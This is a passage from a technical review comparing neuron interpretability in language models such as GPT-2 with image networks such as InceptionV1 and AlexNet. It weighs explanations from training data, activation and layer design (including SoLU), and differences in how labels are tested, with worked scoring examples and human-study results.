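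The training task mattered too. Labels on the same channel were more closely related in the classifiers than in the translation networks. Na and colleagues suggest that a classifier can treat words with similar meanings alike because they usually indicate the same class, while a translation network has to distinguish them to choose the right word. InceptionV1 is a classifier, whereas GPT-2 has to choose particular words, as a translation network does. Some of the simplicity that people attribute to convolution may therefore come from training networks to classify images.

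## Explanation from layer design: activation functions

InceptionV1 and GPT-2 differ in several design choices that have little to do with images or language. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, while GPT-2 uses GELU. InceptionV1's widest layer has 1,024 channels, while each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons. GPT-2's neurons also read from and write to a residual stream, which InceptionV1 lacks. If some of these choices make neurons harder to interpret, part of the gap in interpretability comes from network design rather than from the difference between images and language.

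The best evidence that design matters comes from *Softmax Linear Units*. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in the design of the MLP activation, then judged neurons from both without knowing which model each came from.

### Making neurons compete

GELU treats each neuron separately. It is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer. They called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

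SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ).

Each neuron's output now depends on the others. In a layer of four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). With (4, 1, 4, 1), the large values suppress the small ones and the output is roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through nearly intact, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of its strength. This was meant to make the network learn to give more features their own neurons.

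The models had from one to 64 layers and from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. For the blinded test, the researchers drew 60 neurons at random from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, at five sizes. For each neuron, one of the researchers typically spent one to two minutes looking at 20 snippets of text on which it was highly active, with the activations highlighted. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

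In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. The increase across the four smaller sizes is much too large to be due to chance, since it is based on 240 neurons of each kind.

Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank in the largest model. They suggest that its neurons may represent concepts too sophisticated for a person to identify in two minutes, or that something about training very deep models weakens the effect.

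The 35% baseline depends heavily on who is judging. One of the three evaluators accepted only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. The stricter evaluator was less willing to ignore small activations. The snippets also rarely included cases where the proposed rule applied but the neuron stayed inactive, so a neuron that responds to only some phrases about music could pass as a general music neuron.

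In some cases the researchers had more evidence than a quick judgement. One neuron in the one-layer SoLU model activates on base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed letters and digits. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output weights show almost directly which next tokens it makes more or less likely. As expected for base64, this neuron makes fragments of random mixed-case text more likely and common English words less likely. Interpretability improved most in the early layers of larger models. The researchers had made almost no progress on those neurons in ordinary models, despite considerable effort, but quickly understood many of them in SoLU models.

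### The features that LayerNorm let back in

SoLU alone made neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. With it, the models performed about as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size. The results above all come from this version.

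LayerNorm also undoes much of the suppression. In a layer of eight neurons, for example, an input with 4 on one neuron and 0 on the rest has the same length as an input with 2 on each of four neurons and 0 on the rest. SoLU turns the first into about 3.5 on one neuron and the second into about 0.44 on each of four, so the second is now only a quarter as long as the first. LayerNorm then rescales both to the same length, so the spread-out feature has as much influence on the rest of the model as the concentrated one.

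The algebra makes the difficulty clearer. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so the denominator of the softmax cancels:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

The division that makes neurons compete therefore doesn't change what the model computes, but it does change the activations researchers recorded, because they recorded them before LayerNorm. Dividing by the layer's total lowers a neuron's value wherever other neurons are strongly active, so the examples with its highest values tend to be those where it dominates the layer. Some of the rise to 60% may come from measuring neurons this way, although training with an exponential instead of GELU also changes the model.

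To look for hidden features, Elhage and colleagues compared text that activated neurons to different degrees, before and after LayerNorm. One neuron responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. A researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the effect looked large. This suggests that the model keeps some features on individual neurons and spreads others thinly across the layer, where SoLU makes them hard to see.

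The extra LayerNorm may account for part of the improvement. In another control, a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, though the estimate is rough because it comes from only 60 of that model's neurons.

Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their test. It examined only strong activations, and they had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have clean strong activations, such as SoLU models. The 60% for SoLU is therefore less trustworthy than the 35% for ordinary models.

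The loss of performance is informative even if the test is weak. Discouraging the models from spreading features across neurons lowered their performance, and giving them a way to do so again restored it. Elhage and colleagues regard this as circumstantial evidence for superposition, but an activation function that is harder to train for some unrelated reason could produce the same pattern.

### Sparser neurons and sparser connections

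Bills and colleagues also found that explanation scores improved when they trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one. Pichat and colleagues report that the scores rose with sparsity. This supports the SoLU result with a different test, in which GPT-4 predicts activations from a written label. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for the improvement, so it is hard to say how much a different activation function would raise GPT-2's low scores.

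Larger changes to the architecture can help too. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) introduces CRATE, a language model of GPT-2's size with sparse coding built into its layers, so that they represent each input with a few active items. Its neurons scored up to 103% higher on interpretability than those of a similarly configured GPT-2, though a doubled score can still be low.

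Designers can also limit the connections between neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes transformers in which each neuron connects to only a few others. For a set of simple algorithmic tasks, the researchers removed the parts of each model that the task didn't need and measured what was left. Bigger, sparser models were more capable and solved the tasks with simpler circuits. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that researchers could trace these circuits to individual neurons and often draw a whole circuit on a whiteboard, but only in models trained this way from the start. Because these results cover small circuits for chosen tasks, they don't show what share of all the neurons has a single meaning.

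Even extreme sparsity doesn't guarantee that each neuron responds to only one feature. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition in the layer, because combinations of active neurons can't represent features. They still found neurons that responded to several unrelated features, as one would expect from their example of a single on-off neuron.

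### ReLU and GELU

InceptionV1 doesn't use SoLU, so the SoLU experiment can't explain why its neurons are easier to interpret than GPT-2's. For that, the difference the two networks actually have, between ReLU and GELU, would need to matter. (AlexNet and the original InceptionV1 do normalise some early layers in a way that lets active channels dampen their neighbours, which is a mild form of competition. None of the experiments above involved an image network.)

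ReLU and GELU never differ by more than about 0.17 for the same input. GELU's small negative outputs could matter for a neuron whose values are mostly close to zero, because features that push it slightly below zero would still affect later layers.

ReLU alone is not enough to prevent polysemantic neurons in a language model. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text in a small model that uses ReLU. That model has only 512 MLP neurons and was trained on 100 billion tokens of varied text, so training strongly favored using each neuron for several features. A GELU model trained under the same conditions might have had more polysemantic neurons.

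ReLU language models can also be about as sparse as image networks. In one such model, trained on nearly 800 billion tokens, *Sparsing Law* (2024) found that the share of inactive neurons approached a limit of 93.5%. That leaves 6.5% active, which is lower than the 11% of cases in which the curve detector 3b:379 is active. But not much about meaning can be inferred from this figure, because a neuron can be active on 6.5% of tokens and still respond to a dozen kinds of phrase.

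The toy networks in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* allow a more direct comparison of activation functions. The main model has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its input features, using fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis k, which is high when most of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. A feature of importance v shares a dimension with others when

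2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ,

where λ is the importance above which a feature gets a full dimension of its own. Below the lower limit, the network ignores the feature. If k is 3 or less, no value of v satisfies both conditions and no features share. For a feature present with probability p, with a strength drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero, k equals 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, features share if their importance is between 12% and 100% of λ. At p = 0.01, the range begins at about 1%.

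The researchers then repeated the experiment with ReLU and GELU, and tested all three functions in the kind of compression model used in *Toy Models*. The general pattern was the same each time, with common features getting either a full dimension or none, and features starting to share dimensions as they became rarer. The details varied with the activation function and even more with the task. When six features had to fit into three dimensions, the compression model made features share dimensions even if one was orders of magnitude more important than the others, while the model that computed a sum did not.

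This suggests that replacing GELU with ReLU would have a smaller effect than changing how rare the features are. But the researchers changed the function to be computed along with the activation function, so they didn't test the two designs on the same task. They also measured how features share dimensions, not how they share neurons. In the squaring model, rotating the neurons leaves the output unchanged because a sum of squares depends only on a vector's length, so a feature can have a full dimension to itself and still be spread over every neuron.

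### Width and the residual stream

The effect of a layer's width depends on how many useful features there are to represent, and nobody knows that number for either network. Width alone seems to favour GPT-2, whose layers have several times as many neurons as InceptionV1's. In the compression model, giving six features five dimensions instead of three stopped the most important feature from sharing a dimension. But toy networks have a fixed list of features, while a larger language model can learn new ones. Elhage and colleagues saw several neurons "split" as their models grew. For instance, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model became separate neurons for particular characters, such as a "3" in a hexadecimal number. Extra neurons may therefore represent finer distinctions instead of reducing how many features share each existing neuron.

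Studies conflict on whether neurons in larger models are harder to interpret. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) measured how strongly neurons favour a single feature in six language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 1,000 random neurons from each. Neurons in the larger models were less monosemantic, which agrees with the lower explanation scores that Atkinson and Feucht describe for larger models. Yet in the blinded human test, the share of interpretable neurons stayed at about a third in ordinary models ranging from one layer to 64. That test looked only at strong activations, so it could have missed a growing number of weaker meanings. Larger models are also deeper and more capable, so none of these results isolates width. *Sparsing Law* varied shape at a fixed number of parameters and found that deeper, narrower models had a smaller share of active neurons, up to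 a point. It didn't test whether those neurons were easier to interpret.

The residual stream is a more promising explanation. In InceptionV1, a layer's inputs are channels that have just passed through ReLU, so its weights connect one neuron directly to another. GPT-2's neurons read from a stream with no privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues expect the pressure towards superposition to be even stronger there. In GPT-2 XL, all 6,400 neurons in a layer receive their input through the stream's 1,600 numbers. If features are already mixed in those numbers, a neuron that detects one feature will also respond slightly to others unless its nonlinearity filters them out.

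Image networks are only a loose test of whether a residual stream makes neurons harder to interpret. ResNet adds each block's output to a running total, much as a transformer does, and it had the largest number of distinct concepts among the networks that Zhou and colleagues compared. But ResNet applies ReLU to the total after each addition, which gives its stream a privileged basis that GPT-2's lacks, and its last layer is much wider than AlexNet's. The SoLU experiments show that the design of an MLP layer affects how interpretable its neurons look. They don't test the residual stream, the design difference most likely to separate GPT-2 from InceptionV1, because the SoLU models and the ordinary models they were paired with all had one.

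## Explanation from measurement: different tests for a good label

In the SoLU experiment, one strict evaluator judged half as many neurons from the ordinary transformer interpretable as the other evaluators did. Changing the test makes a much bigger difference than changing the evaluator. Published shares of interpretable neurons in language models range from 0.3% to 35%. The low figure counts GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, and the high figure counts neurons that people judged interpretable in ordinary transformers. The models differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold range.

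Estimates for image networks also vary widely. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters found 76% of units interpretable, while 39% passed Network Dissection. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed people computer-generated images designed to excite each unit. At least 80% of viewers saw a familiar object, animal or place for only 4.3% of units in that layer. Their AlexNet had learned from photographs of objects instead of scenes, and they told viewers to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

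The size of the gap therefore depends on which figures one compares. AlexNet's 76% is about 250 times GPT-2's 0.3%, but only about twice the 35%, which comes from a test much more like AlexNet's. According to the measurement explanation, much of the reported gap comes from comparing an easy test on images with a hard test on language.

### Three ways to test a label

Most tests record how strongly the neuron responds to each input and whether the label applies to that input, then compare the two lists of numbers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that 19 published methods fit this form, including the three behind the figures above.

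The top-examples test counts how many of the inputs that activate the neuron most fit the label. It doesn't cover weaker responses or inputs that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive. The AlexNet ratings and the 35% figure come from tests of this kind.

Network Dissection's overlap test compares the 0.5% of positions where a unit responds most strongly with all the positions that show the concept. A unit scores lower if it misses part of the concept or responds to something else. But any response below that cutoff counts as no response.

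In the prediction test, which Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2, a model called the simulator predicts a neuron's activations from its label. The score measures how well these predictions correlate with the real activations, both weak and strong. It also depends on how well the simulator applies the label.

### One neuron under every test

The tests can give different results for the same neuron. In an invented example, concept A appears at 300 of 100,000 positions, and the neuron's activation is 10 at each. Its activation is about 3 at another 6,000 positions, which show various unrelated things, and 0 everywhere else. A researcher looks at the strongest examples and labels the neuron "A".

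All of the top 20 examples show A. The top 0.5% consists of the 300 positions with A and 200 others. The overlap is therefore 300/500, or 0.60, which is 15 times Network Dissection's pass mark.

For the correlation, suppose the simulator predicts 1 wherever A is present and 0 elsewhere. The predictions average 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.0547, and the activations average 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.892. The average product of the two is 0.03, so

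correlation = (0.03 − 0.003 × 0.21) / (0.0547 × 0.892) ≈ 0.60.

The label easily passes the top-examples and overlap tests, but its correlation falls well short of 0.8. Correlation is the best guide here because only 14% of the neuron's total activation comes from positions with A, and the other two tests miss most of the rest.

The passing thresholds matter as much as the formulas. The neuron would pass the overlap test even if only 31 of its top 500 positions showed A. To reach a correlation of 0.8, it would have to respond to unrelated things at about 1,900 positions or fewer, down from 6,000.

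The test for GPT-2's neurons was slightly less strict, however. In the version with added excerpts, half of the scoring text came from places where the neuron was highly active. For the invented neuron, ten excerpts of 64 tokens chosen this way would contain about six positions with A and 38 with unrelated things. The correlation would then be about 0.80, right at the threshold. With five random excerpts alone, there is a 38% chance that A never appears, so the label would have nothing to predict.

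Huang and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts any activation above zero. Under this test, the label "A" covers 300 of the invented neuron's 6,300 active positions, so its F1 score would be about 0.09.

| Test | Score for the label "A" | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 examples | 100% | 80% |
| Overlap with the top 0.5% of positions | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Correlation over all positions | 0.60 | 0.8 |
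| Correlation over top and random excerpts | about 0.80 | 0.8 |
| F1, counting any activation | about 0.09 | none set |

The example supports only part of the measurement explanation. A neuron with many unrelated weak responses can pass both tests that researchers used on image networks, so the image results may overstate how interpretable those networks' neurons are. But the same neuron would nearly pass the test that most GPT-2 neurons failed, so strictness about weak responses can't be the whole reason for the 0.3%.

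### Testing the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether different tests can detect a bad label. They took neurons with known labels and changed which inputs each label covered. They made a label too narrow by randomly removing about half of its inputs, and too broad by randomly adding about as many inputs as it already had. A reliable test should give both altered labels a lower score than the original.

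They ran this check on neurons from vision and language models. The top-examples test never gave a lower score to a label that was too broad, because if a neuron responds only to pets, "animal" fits all its top examples as well as "pet" does. The overlap test and correlation over all inputs gave the overly broad label a lower score for more than 99% of neurons. Correlation over a mixture of top and random inputs, the kind of sample used for GPT-2, did so for only about 60%.

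The research group EleutherAI also considers random text a weak check on whether a label is too broad. Broad labels for GPT-2's neurons therefore probably scored too high, which makes it harder to attribute GPT-2's low scores to an unfair test.

Labels that are too narrow are more relevant to polysemanticity, since a label that names only one of a neuron's five meanings is too narrow. The top-examples test caught nearly all of the narrowed labels, but in practice it can reveal a second meaning only if that meaning produces some of the neuron's strongest activations.

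Gale and colleagues found similar disagreements in units from real image networks. One AlexNet unit appears to detect monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most show monarchs. But the network correctly classified 1,241 photographs of monarchs, and the other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly than those 60. Of these, 72 didn't activate it at all. This unit is in a fully connected layer, so it isn't a channel. Gale and colleagues also examined the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in versions of GoogLeNet and VGG-16. For each unit, fewer than 75% of the top 60 photographs were labeled as buses. This check can undercount buses because each photograph has only one official label, so a bus in the background of a street scene doesn't count.

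Language neurons also score very differently on different tests. *DUNE* (2026) reports four scores for the same neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model: 63.4 for automatic labelling, 71.7 on a test based on text embeddings, 20.5 for spotting an example that doesn't belong, and 2.0 for simulating activations. The scales aren't directly comparable, but the embedding score alone would give a very different impression from the simulation score alone. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly combine several tests, including tests of whether a label correctly describes a neuron's effect on the model's behaviour.

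### Why pictures are easier to judge

The top-examples test is harder with text. Raters of AlexNet's neurons saw 15 image patches, which a person can take in within seconds. The evaluators in *Softmax Linear Units* had one to two minutes for 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long. Even at 100 words per snippet, that is 2,000 words, or about eight minutes of ordinary reading, so they had to skim the highlighted tokens. Skimming probably lowered the 35% figure, because it makes it easy to miss a neuron that depends on the wider context or on which word is likely to come next.

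Feature visualisation is also easier with images, because a program can adjust pixel values gradually, whereas there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A program can instead adjust the vectors that represent tokens, but the result may not correspond to any real word. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) adapts the approach to a language model, but nothing in text is as easy to recognise as the curves that appear in images optimised for InceptionV1's curve detectors.

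Generated images don't always show what a unit detects. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Gale and colleagues compared the object people saw in these images with the photograph that activated the unit most. Even among units whose images most people recognised, the two matched only about a third of the time. This figure is rough because only around 11 units were clear enough for the comparison.

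The range of possible labels favours language models, since GPT-4 can write any phrase while Network Dissection has a fixed list. But OpenAI points out that a neuron may represent a concept that people have no word for, which a short phrase might not capture.

Network Dissection offsets its fixed list with a low pass mark of 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this mark surprisingly low, objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain it, and notes that even their best example units score no more than 0.30. The lack of an explanation is the stronger objection, because the 0.5% threshold limits how high even an excellent unit can score.

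Selection also makes the comparison unfair. InceptionV1's curve detectors are the best-known interpretable neurons, and researchers picked them for close study. Elhage and colleagues say the aim was to establish beyond doubt that at least some neurons are interpretable. Ten well-chosen examples can do that, but they aren't comparable to an average over all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It would be fairer to compare them with the best language neurons, such as those for French or Go code. Selection can't explain the AlexNet figures, though, because Bau and colleagues tested every unit in each layer.

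### A different meaning on every dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give the strongest warning about top examples in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a transformer language model that processes whole sentences. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four collections of text: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from online novels.

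In the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one of these collections could have written a convincing label that failed on the others.

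Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But when they combined the collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions in activation space seemed just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are often close neighbours, so they have something in common. That theme belongs to one small cluster and needn't hold elsewhere along the direction. Some patterns may also have been imaginary, since annotators differed widely in how many they reported.

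These "neurons" are the 768 numbers in the final layer's vector for a special token that stands for the whole sentence, not MLP neurons. That vector does not come directly from an element-wise nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect its axes to be meaningful. The result is strong evidence that a shared theme among top examples can mislead, though its bearing on GPT-2's MLP neurons is weak.

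The same could happen with images, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest looking for it. The choice of test can also affect whether single neurons seem special. When researchers judged image units by their top examples, random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as single units, but the mixtures looked less meaningful under Network Dissection's overlap test.

### Better labels for the same neurons

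A neuron with a clear meaning can still score low if its label is bad. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, trained a model to label all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They labelled each neuron's strongest positive and negative activations separately, so that one phrase didn't have to cover two unrelated patterns. For each set, the model wrote 25 candidate labels, and the researchers kept the one that best predicted the activations on other text.

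The score can depend heavily on which candidate label is chosen. One neuron activates on pieces of words such as "ab", "LAB" and "stab". Of five candidate labels, the one that listed these fragments scored 0.86, while the others scored between 0.01 and 0.28. One low-scoring label described the neuron as responding to mentions of stability and reliability, presumably because words like "stable" contain such fragments.

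For 100 random neurons, the trained model's labels averaged 0.61. A human expert's labels averaged 0.55, even though the expert could see each label's score and revise the label to improve it. Much of this success came from the simulator, which Choi and colleagues had also trained for the task. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the same labels for the same neurons scored more than 0.2 lower, averaging 0.38 for the trained model and 0.34 for the expert.

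It is unclear which simulator gives the better measure. The trained simulator is better at the task, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned links between labels and activations that wouldn't make sense to a person. Neither figure is directly comparable with GPT-2 XL's average, because the model and the mix of scoring text differ.

Experiments on GPT-2 produced smaller gains. Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write labels from plain text followed by a list of the words that activated the neuron most, instead of a table of tokens and numbers. The average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and human ratings of labels for better-explained neurons rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. OpenAI also improved GPT-4's labels by asking it to think of possible counterexamples and then revise each label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

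### Language neurons that remain unexplained

Many language model neurons still lack a good explanation even with better labels and fairer tests. In GPT-2 XL, directions optimised to be easy to explain scored far higher than the neurons in the same layer, and a faulty test can't account for that difference.

Allowing several labels per neuron doesn't solve the problem either. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split a neuron's strong responses into separate meanings, label each one, and improve the labels over several rounds using the neuron's real activations. The method found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Even after revision, the average correlation in the layers tested was between 0.39 and 0.66. The method used only text that strongly activated each neuron, so these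 scores don't reflect any further meanings among the weaker responses.

Labels can also fail when people use them, as Huang and colleagues found with the best-scoring labels for GPT-2 neurons. Choi and colleagues found that some Llama neurons with labels about the Bible were active on text unrelated to it.

The gap remains even when the tests are similar. Judged by top examples, about 65% of neurons in ordinary transformers had no clear theme, compared with 24% of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Some of that difference may arise because the language evaluators had little time to read and had to find a pattern themselves, while AlexNet's raters only had to accept or reject a phrase someone else had written. The comparison still suggests a real gap, but it is closer to twofold than to the 250-fold gap between the most extreme figures.

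## Comparisons that hold data, architecture or test fixed

Comparing InceptionV1 with GPT-2 can't show why one has more interpretable neurons, because the models differ in data, architecture and the tests researchers used on them. Comparisons that hold one of these factors fixed are more useful. The table shows what each of the four explanations would predict if it were the only cause. A "gap" means one kind of neuron is clearly easier to interpret than the other.

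| Explanation | Same images, convolutional network and transformer | Same test, image network and language model | Same architecture, images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No gap | Gap | Gap |
| Convolution | Gap | Gap | No gap |
| Layer design | Gap | Gap | No gap |
| Measurement | No gap | No gap | Gap only if the tests differ |

If several explanations are partly right, holding one factor fixed should shrink the gap but not eliminate it. The convolution and layer design explanations predict the same results here, so telling them apart requires a network that has convolutions but otherwise resembles a transformer.

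### The same images, different architectures

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image networks using a task that needs no labels. For each unit, a participant saw nine photographs that activate it most and nine that activate it least. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activates the unit more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

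Six of the networks were older convolutional networks: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50 and three versions of ResNet-50. The seventh was ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with GELU and other design choices taken from transformers. The last two were versions of the vision transformer ViT-B. One ResNet-50 and one ViT-B were trained with CLIP's method on 400 million captioned images, while their ordinary counterparts were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs.

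The researchers drew 84 random units from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. Across all conditions, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and care.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Assuming they guessed when they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, although ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the group. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so they could have missed smaller ones.

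This is strong evidence against convolution as the main cause of recognisable image neurons. Attention lets even the early layers of ViT-B combine information from the whole picture, yet people did nearly as well with its units. ConvNeXt's low score suggests that newer design choices matter more than the absence of convolution. ViT-B has GELU and a residual stream much like GPT-2's, so its result is also evidence against the idea that these features alone make neurons hard to recognise.

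Training on far more images had little effect on the average interpretability score. The data explanation might predict a decline, since a network trained on 400 times as many images can learn much rarer features. In the two CLIP networks, however, later layers scored higher than earlier ones, a trend that was much weaker in their ordinary counterparts. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones.

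They also checked whether rarely active units are easier to recognise, and found no meaningful relationship. This is only weak evidence about feature density, because a unit that responds to ten rare features can be active as often as one that responds to a single common feature.

### From nine networks to 835

Testing every unit this way would cost too much, so researchers have tried to replace the participants with a program. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, the program chose the new photograph most similar to any one of the nine strongest examples. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an agreement score of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well in later layers.

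Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a similarity measure tuned to human judgements. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new photographs with high and low activation, and E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of examples. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ( α × [ s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) ] ).

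The sigmoid σ turns the difference into a probability p, and the constant α sets how sharply p changes with the difference. The researchers fitted α using 5% of the units that people had already scored. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

The automated scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for individual units, close to the limit of 0.82 set by noise in the human data. For network averages, the correlation was 0.98. To check the scores further, the researchers tested 236 participants on the 42 units with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, leaving out units that people had already judged. Participants did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones.

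The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Each network's average score fell within a narrow range, from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) scored highest, so the best-known image neurons come from an unusually favourable network.

Linear layers, the kind that make up a transformer's MLP, scored slightly higher than convolutional layers, which is the opposite of what the convolution explanation predicts. However, this result may be weak evidence about MLP neurons, because Zimmermann and colleagues describe the linear layers they took from vision transformers as part of the attention heads.

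More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. The same trade-off appeared when the researchers trained a ResNet-50. Its average interpretability score peaked at around 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with complex ones. But Network Dissection found more distinct concepts in AlexNet's last layer as training went on, so the trade-off may depend on the test.

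Wider layers also scored higher, as one would expect if features share neurons because there are too few neurons. But the study didn't vary width on its own, and width may correlate with depth, which also affected the scores.

### What the strongest activations leave out

The choice task is an easy test. Its automated version uses only the 200 photographs that activate a unit most and the 200 that activate it least, out of about 1.2 million. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested units in ResNet-50 and its CLIP version on a harder task, taking the new photographs from less extreme points in each unit's activation range. Accuracy fell sharply, even at the 99th percentile. Units that scored high on the easy version didn't necessarily score high on the harder one.

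When the researchers plotted activations for 15 GoogLeNet units, each distribution had one peak and tapered off smoothly. The plots gave no sign that the strongest photographs formed a separate cluster with its own meaning, which might have made the drop misleading. People seem to have understood only a unit's strongest activations. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports a similar decline in its automated test, both for neurons and for directions combining several neurons.

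People took the harder versions of the test only with these two convolutional networks, so the human results can't show whether accuracy would have fallen more for transformer units. ViT-B's units could respond weakly to many more unrelated images than GoogLeNet's do, and people could still score about 80% on them in the easier version.

A unit can also do well on this task if it responds strongly to several different things. If it responds to cat faces and car fronts, the nine examples will probably include both, and a participant can match a new cat to the cats or a new car to the cars. Participants can also ignore the strong examples and use what the weakest ones have in common. In the convolutional networks, the researchers measured many units before ReLU, where low activations can be strongly negative. ReLU sets these negative values to zero, so the next layer may never receive the pattern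 the participant used.

Convolution is therefore not needed to make a unit's strongest responses to images recognisable. This task can't show whether convolution reduces the number of meanings per neuron.

### The same test on images and text

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, applied one labelling method to an image classifier and a text model. The method extends Network Dissection by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes a unit that responds to water that isn't blue. The search starts with single concepts, adds one at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest intersection over union at each step.

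Mu and Andreas labelled all 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Their text model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It encodes both sentences with a recurrent network, then passes the result to an MLP with ReLU neurons. They studied the 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer. Their concepts for text were individual words, parts of speech, and how many words the two sentences share.

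For images, the average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. For text, scores were still rising beyond 30 concepts. This could mean the text neurons had more meanings. But the text concepts were mostly single words, so a simple theme like indoor activities might need a long list of words.

The example text neurons in Mu and Andreas's paper scored between 0.118 and 0.586 with formulas of up to five concepts. These scores aren't comparable with the much lower image average, because an image unit counted as active only at its strongest 0.5% of positions, while a text neuron counted as active whenever its value was above zero. Mu and Andreas also left out text neurons active on fewer than 5% of sentence pairs.

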